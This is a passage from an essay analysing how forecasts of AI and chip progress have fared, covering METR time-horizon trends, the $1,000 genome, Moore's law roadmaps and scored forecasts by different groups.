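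In *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect such frictions to eventually bend the curve into an S-shape, as they usually do in finite systems, but say it is unknown when. They think automated AI research has only just begun. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A year is less time than it takes to build a large data centre, so we can infer little from this about what happens when the growth of compute slows.

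Before these results, forecasters expected the bottlenecks to limit acceleration early. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, experts gave a median 20.5% chance of a threefold acceleration, and skilled generalist forecasters gave 18%, even if AI did better than human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects.

### Can a capability chart become a target?

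AI's progress may also speed itself up by changing what people aim for and invest in. The chip industry planned around Moore's law, and Moore said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Critics of METR's time-horizon chart argue that it has a similar effect, since it gives developers a score to beat and investors a reason to pay for the next model. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia picked the performance of AI agents on long tasks as the one exponential trend to bet on, and cited METR's measurements.

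The chart can't have started the trend, because METR published it in March 2025 and the trend goes back to 2019. Progress sped up with reasoning models, but these also came out six months before the chart. The chart may have helped keep the trend going since then by attracting money, but the evidence is mostly a few remarks by investors, who had many other reasons to spend. The chart is also less useful for coordination than the chip roadmaps were, since an AI company can release a better model without waiting for others to finish their part.

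Developers can also raise a model's score by training it for the kind of task the test measures, without improving it as much at other work. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits this explanation, though it is only one test. So does METR's suggestion that some companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. If a chart mainly attracts money and researchers, the progress it encourages is as real as the progress in chips. But if developers respond mainly by training for the test, the trend could continue after progress on other work has slowed, and a forecaster would notice only by also following tests that developers don't train for.

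## How well have forecasts from these trends done?

Most predictions that a chip or AI trend would soon end have been premature. Forecasts that extended a trend did well until it broke, and then some were off by a factor of about seven.

### Chips

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, at Caltech, calculated how small a transistor could get before its insulator failed or current broke through between source and drain. They concluded that channels could shrink about tenfold, which would allow 10 million to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. Nvidia's B200 chip has about 13 billion per square centimetre. In 1999 Paul Packan, an Intel engineer, warned in the journal *Science* that transistors were nearing limits for which nobody had a solution, including leakage through the gate insulator. Leakage was a real problem, but in 2007 Intel switched to a different insulating material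 and the transistor count kept doubling. Both forecasts described the limits of transistor designs known at the time, which engineers later changed.

Robert Colwell, formerly Intel's chief chip architect, did better in 2013. He expected Moore's law to end in 2020 or 2022, and thought economics would end it before physics did. Patel and Ahmad estimate that the cost per transistor stopped falling at TSMC in about 2022, so Colwell was right about cost. But he was wrong about the transistor count, which is still doubling every two years in the largest packages.

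Forecasts that extended the trends also had mixed results. Intel engineers published predictions in 1989 for the processors of 2000, and in 1996 for those of 2011. The industry's 2001 roadmap forecast clock speeds through 2016.

| Forecast | For the year | Predicted | Actual, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | 50 million transistors | 42 million |
| Intel, 1989 | 2000 | 0.25 gigahertz | 1.5 gigahertz |
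| Intel, 1996 | 2011 | 1 billion transistors | 1 billion |
| Intel, 1996 | 2011 | 10 gigahertz | 3.5 gigahertz |
| Industry roadmap, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 gigahertz | 4 gigahertz |

Intel's engineers made two forecasts, over 11 and 15 years. Both were close on transistors, but on clock speed the first was too low by a factor of six and the second too high by a factor of three. The roadmap's error is the most instructive because its forecast already included a slowdown. It had clock speed doubling about every 3.7 years, compared with every 2.2 years before 2000, and was still too high by a factor of seven.

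### The $1,000 genome

In October 2010 an Illumina employee, Suzanne Wakelin, predicted a $1,000 genome within a couple of years. Physics Today noted that others had made similar claims before, but said the rapid progress supported her optimism. NHGRI had just put the cost at under $40,000, and it seemed to be falling tenfold a year. At that rate, it would fall 40-fold in 1.6 years, reaching $1,000 around the middle of 2012.

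NHGRI estimated that sequencing a genome cost $6,618 in October 2012. Illumina announced a $1,000 genome in early 2014, a little over a year later than Wakelin had expected. NHGRI's estimate, which covers more of the costs than Illumina's figure, was still $1,245 in October 2015 and first fell below $1,000 around 2019, about seven years late.

The opposite forecast also did poorly, though Carlson's explanation of the stall in prices, on which he based it, held up better. In 2014 he expected no substantial fall in price without a serious competitor to Illumina, but Illumina's own new machines cut the cost threefold the next year.

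### One AI forecast, worked through

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of about one hour, and that this had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Continuing that trend for the 20 months to November 2026 gives 2.9 doublings and a forecast of about 7 hours. Progress had been faster in the latest year of data, so a forecaster could have assumed a doubling every four months, which gives five doublings and a forecast of 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of 3.7, and the one from the recent trend was too high by a factor of 1.2.

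Farmer and Lafond's error formula shows how surprising the larger miss should be. A seven-month doubling time is a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year. Their fitted line between speed and volatility then gives

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 ≈ 0.92

The record from 2019 to 2025 contains six yearly changes, so m = 6, and 20 months is 1.67 years:

standard error ≈ 0.92 × √(1.67 + 1.67²/6) ≈ 1.34

One standard deviation is therefore a factor of e^1.34, or about 3.8, and the long-run forecast missed by almost exactly that much. This error is consistent with the formula, but the test was easy to pass because the range within one standard deviation is wide, from about 2 to 28 hours. Even if AI had made no progress and the time horizon had stayed at one hour, the error would have been only 1.5 standard deviations.

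The calculation also applies the formula well beyond the evidence for it. Farmer and Lafond fitted their line to costs, not to hours of human work, and their fastest technology, DNA sequencing, improved at only 0.84 a year. METR also changed its tasks twice between the two measurements. A consistent error in the human completion times would cancel out on a fixed set of tasks, but it may not here.

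A narrower forecast based on METR's interval of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time since 2019 would have failed. Starting from one hour, it gives a range of about 7 to 14 hours. The doubling-time interval describes how precisely the data determine a single constant trend, so it leaves out the chance that the trend will change. The starting point was also uncertain, since METR's revised estimate for the best model of March 2025 is 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

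Forecasters should not always use the most recent trend, because the same test gives a different result when it starts at the end of 2025. METR's best estimate of the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, was 320 minutes, and its estimate of the doubling time depended on how far back the data went.

| Trend used | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Reported figure divided by forecast |
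|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2025: since 2019 | 7 months | 7 hours | 3.7 |
| From March 2025: recent pace | 4 months | 32 hours | 0.8 |
| From November 2025: since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 1.4 |
| From November 2025: since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 0.7 |
| From November 2025: since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 0.3 |

This time the newest trend gave the worst forecast, which was too high by a factor of more than three. The change of tasks may explain part of that. An increase from 320 minutes to 27 hours in a year is a doubling every 5.1 months, but Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of 3.6 months. The same model may therefore get a shorter time horizon on the harder tasks.

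Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and 20% on more than about 40. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours. The November figure is close to her first forecast and far below her second. The year isn't quite over, and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test the second guess. Still, the 12-hour estimate that changed her mind was very imprecise, and she seems to have raised her forecast too much in response.

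Some forecasts based on mechanisms were also too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes reasonably compelling arguments that AI would improve very fast in 2025 because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. This could have led to a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours by METR's original estimate. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jumps. METR's estimates passed 8 hours six months later.

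### How did different groups do?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though Todd says only a little. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

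"A little" understates the error. If time horizons double every four months, a one-year delay is an eightfold error. But the other groups made large errors too.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
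| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

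The last forecast was made in December 2024, when the researchers expected to wait about 30 years for something that took less than two. Todd also thought it unlikely, giving it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had thought that finding a new idea might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This resembles the correction Kahneman and Tversky recommend, but it made his forecasts worse. He also misread low benchmark scores. When ability rises steadily on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like going from 10% to 12%.

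*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, has been among the most accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. Its revenue forecast was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion.

These results come from a single period, and most of the questions depend on the same underlying progress in AI. If one forecast was too low, the others were likely to be too low as well, so a dozen misses are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they appear. Progress on tests beat expectations, but most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Naam similarly finds that work inside OpenAI and Google lags far behind the extrapolations.

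Forecasts for a single year went better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The best FrontierMath score had recently jumped from 2% to 24%, when OpenAI's o3 arrived, so a forecaster who took that jump into account had much less left to predict. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

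### What forecasters assumed about hardware and algorithms

An older set of forecasts covers the inputs to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. About 30 of the superforecasters also answered questions about computing. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares their median answers with the assumptions in Cotra's model of when companies could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. The last column of the table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the actual pace.

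| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra | Estimated pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing halves | Every 4.1 years, 2024–2050 | Every 2.5 years | Every 1.7 years since 2023 |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles | Every 8.4 years, 2024–2050 | Every 2.5 years | Every 6.6 months |
| Compute needed for a given result halves | Every 1.6 years, 2024–2030 | Every 2 to 3.5 years | Every 9 months, up to 2022 |

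Both forecasts underestimated growth in every input. Cotra came closer on money and hardware, and the superforecasters came closer on algorithms, though their question covered only image recognition.

The largest error was in the spending forecast. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. Doubling $35 million every 8.4 years gives about $300 million in 2050. At the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has since measured, spending would rise from $61 million to $300 million in about 15 months. The forecast for 2050 can now come true only if spending on the largest runs falls and stays low.

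The superforecasters' forecast for the price of computing could still come true. It implies an 81-fold fall by 2050, which would take 11 years at the current pace. If chips then stopped getting cheaper, the forecast would be right for 2050 despite being wrong for most of the years before it.

Many of them never extended a trend. Hadshar reports that they instead estimated the current cost of a training run and applied a modest multiplier. Hadshar also reports that some used old data and so predicted future computing prices that were higher than current ones. We can therefore learn little from their errors about whether extrapolation works, except that ignoring an exponential trend can be worse than extending it. The experts' forecasts were generally closer to Cotra's.

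People who did extrapolate were also too cautious at first. In 2023 Epoch AI published a model that extended the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. Epoch first assumed that spending on training would grow by 34% to 91% a year. In October it raised the range to 146% to 246%, after fitting the trend to all notable training runs instead of only the largest. It has since measured growth of 250% a year, or 3.5-fold, just above the revised range.

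Such differences compound over decades. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, while Cotra's own estimate in 2022 was 2040. Epoch AI's model gave 2029. It is too early to judge any of these dates, but the superforecasters' inputs have been the least accurate so far.

### Does recent success show that extrapolation works?

Forecasts that extend an exponential trend one year at a time will be right every year until the trend breaks, so their success is little evidence that long-range forecasts will be right. The trend in clock speed held from 1981 until shortly after 2000. A forecast made each year that it would continue for one more year would have been right about 20 times in a row before the first failure. Ten-year forecasts made over the same period would have been right only about half the time, because all those made after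 the early 1990s covered years after the trend broke. Forecasts of METR's time horizon have been tested for less than two years.

The successful forecasts are still some evidence that the trend will continue. Suppose that in March 2025 a forecaster thought AI's trend had either a 10% or a 40% chance of ending in any given year, and considered the two equally likely. The trend would have an 84% chance of surviving 20 months in the first case and a 43% chance in the second. After seeing it survive, the forecaster should put about 66% on the first case, which lowers the chance that the trend ends in the next year from 25% to 20%. That change is small compared with how much confidence people tend to gain from a run of correct forecasts.

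The fact that the trend has continued so far is strong evidence only against theories that predicted a break by now, such as the plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted for mid-2025. It doesn't help us choose between a forecast that AI will keep improving at the same pace into the 2030s and one that it will slow around 2028, when growth in computing power may slow, because both forecasts gave the same results for 2026.

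AI's trend also broke, and the break happened to be upward. A forecaster who assumed the seven-month doubling time would hold was therefore wrong. This is a reason to take breaks in both directions seriously and to give a range much wider than the scatter around the recent trend line.
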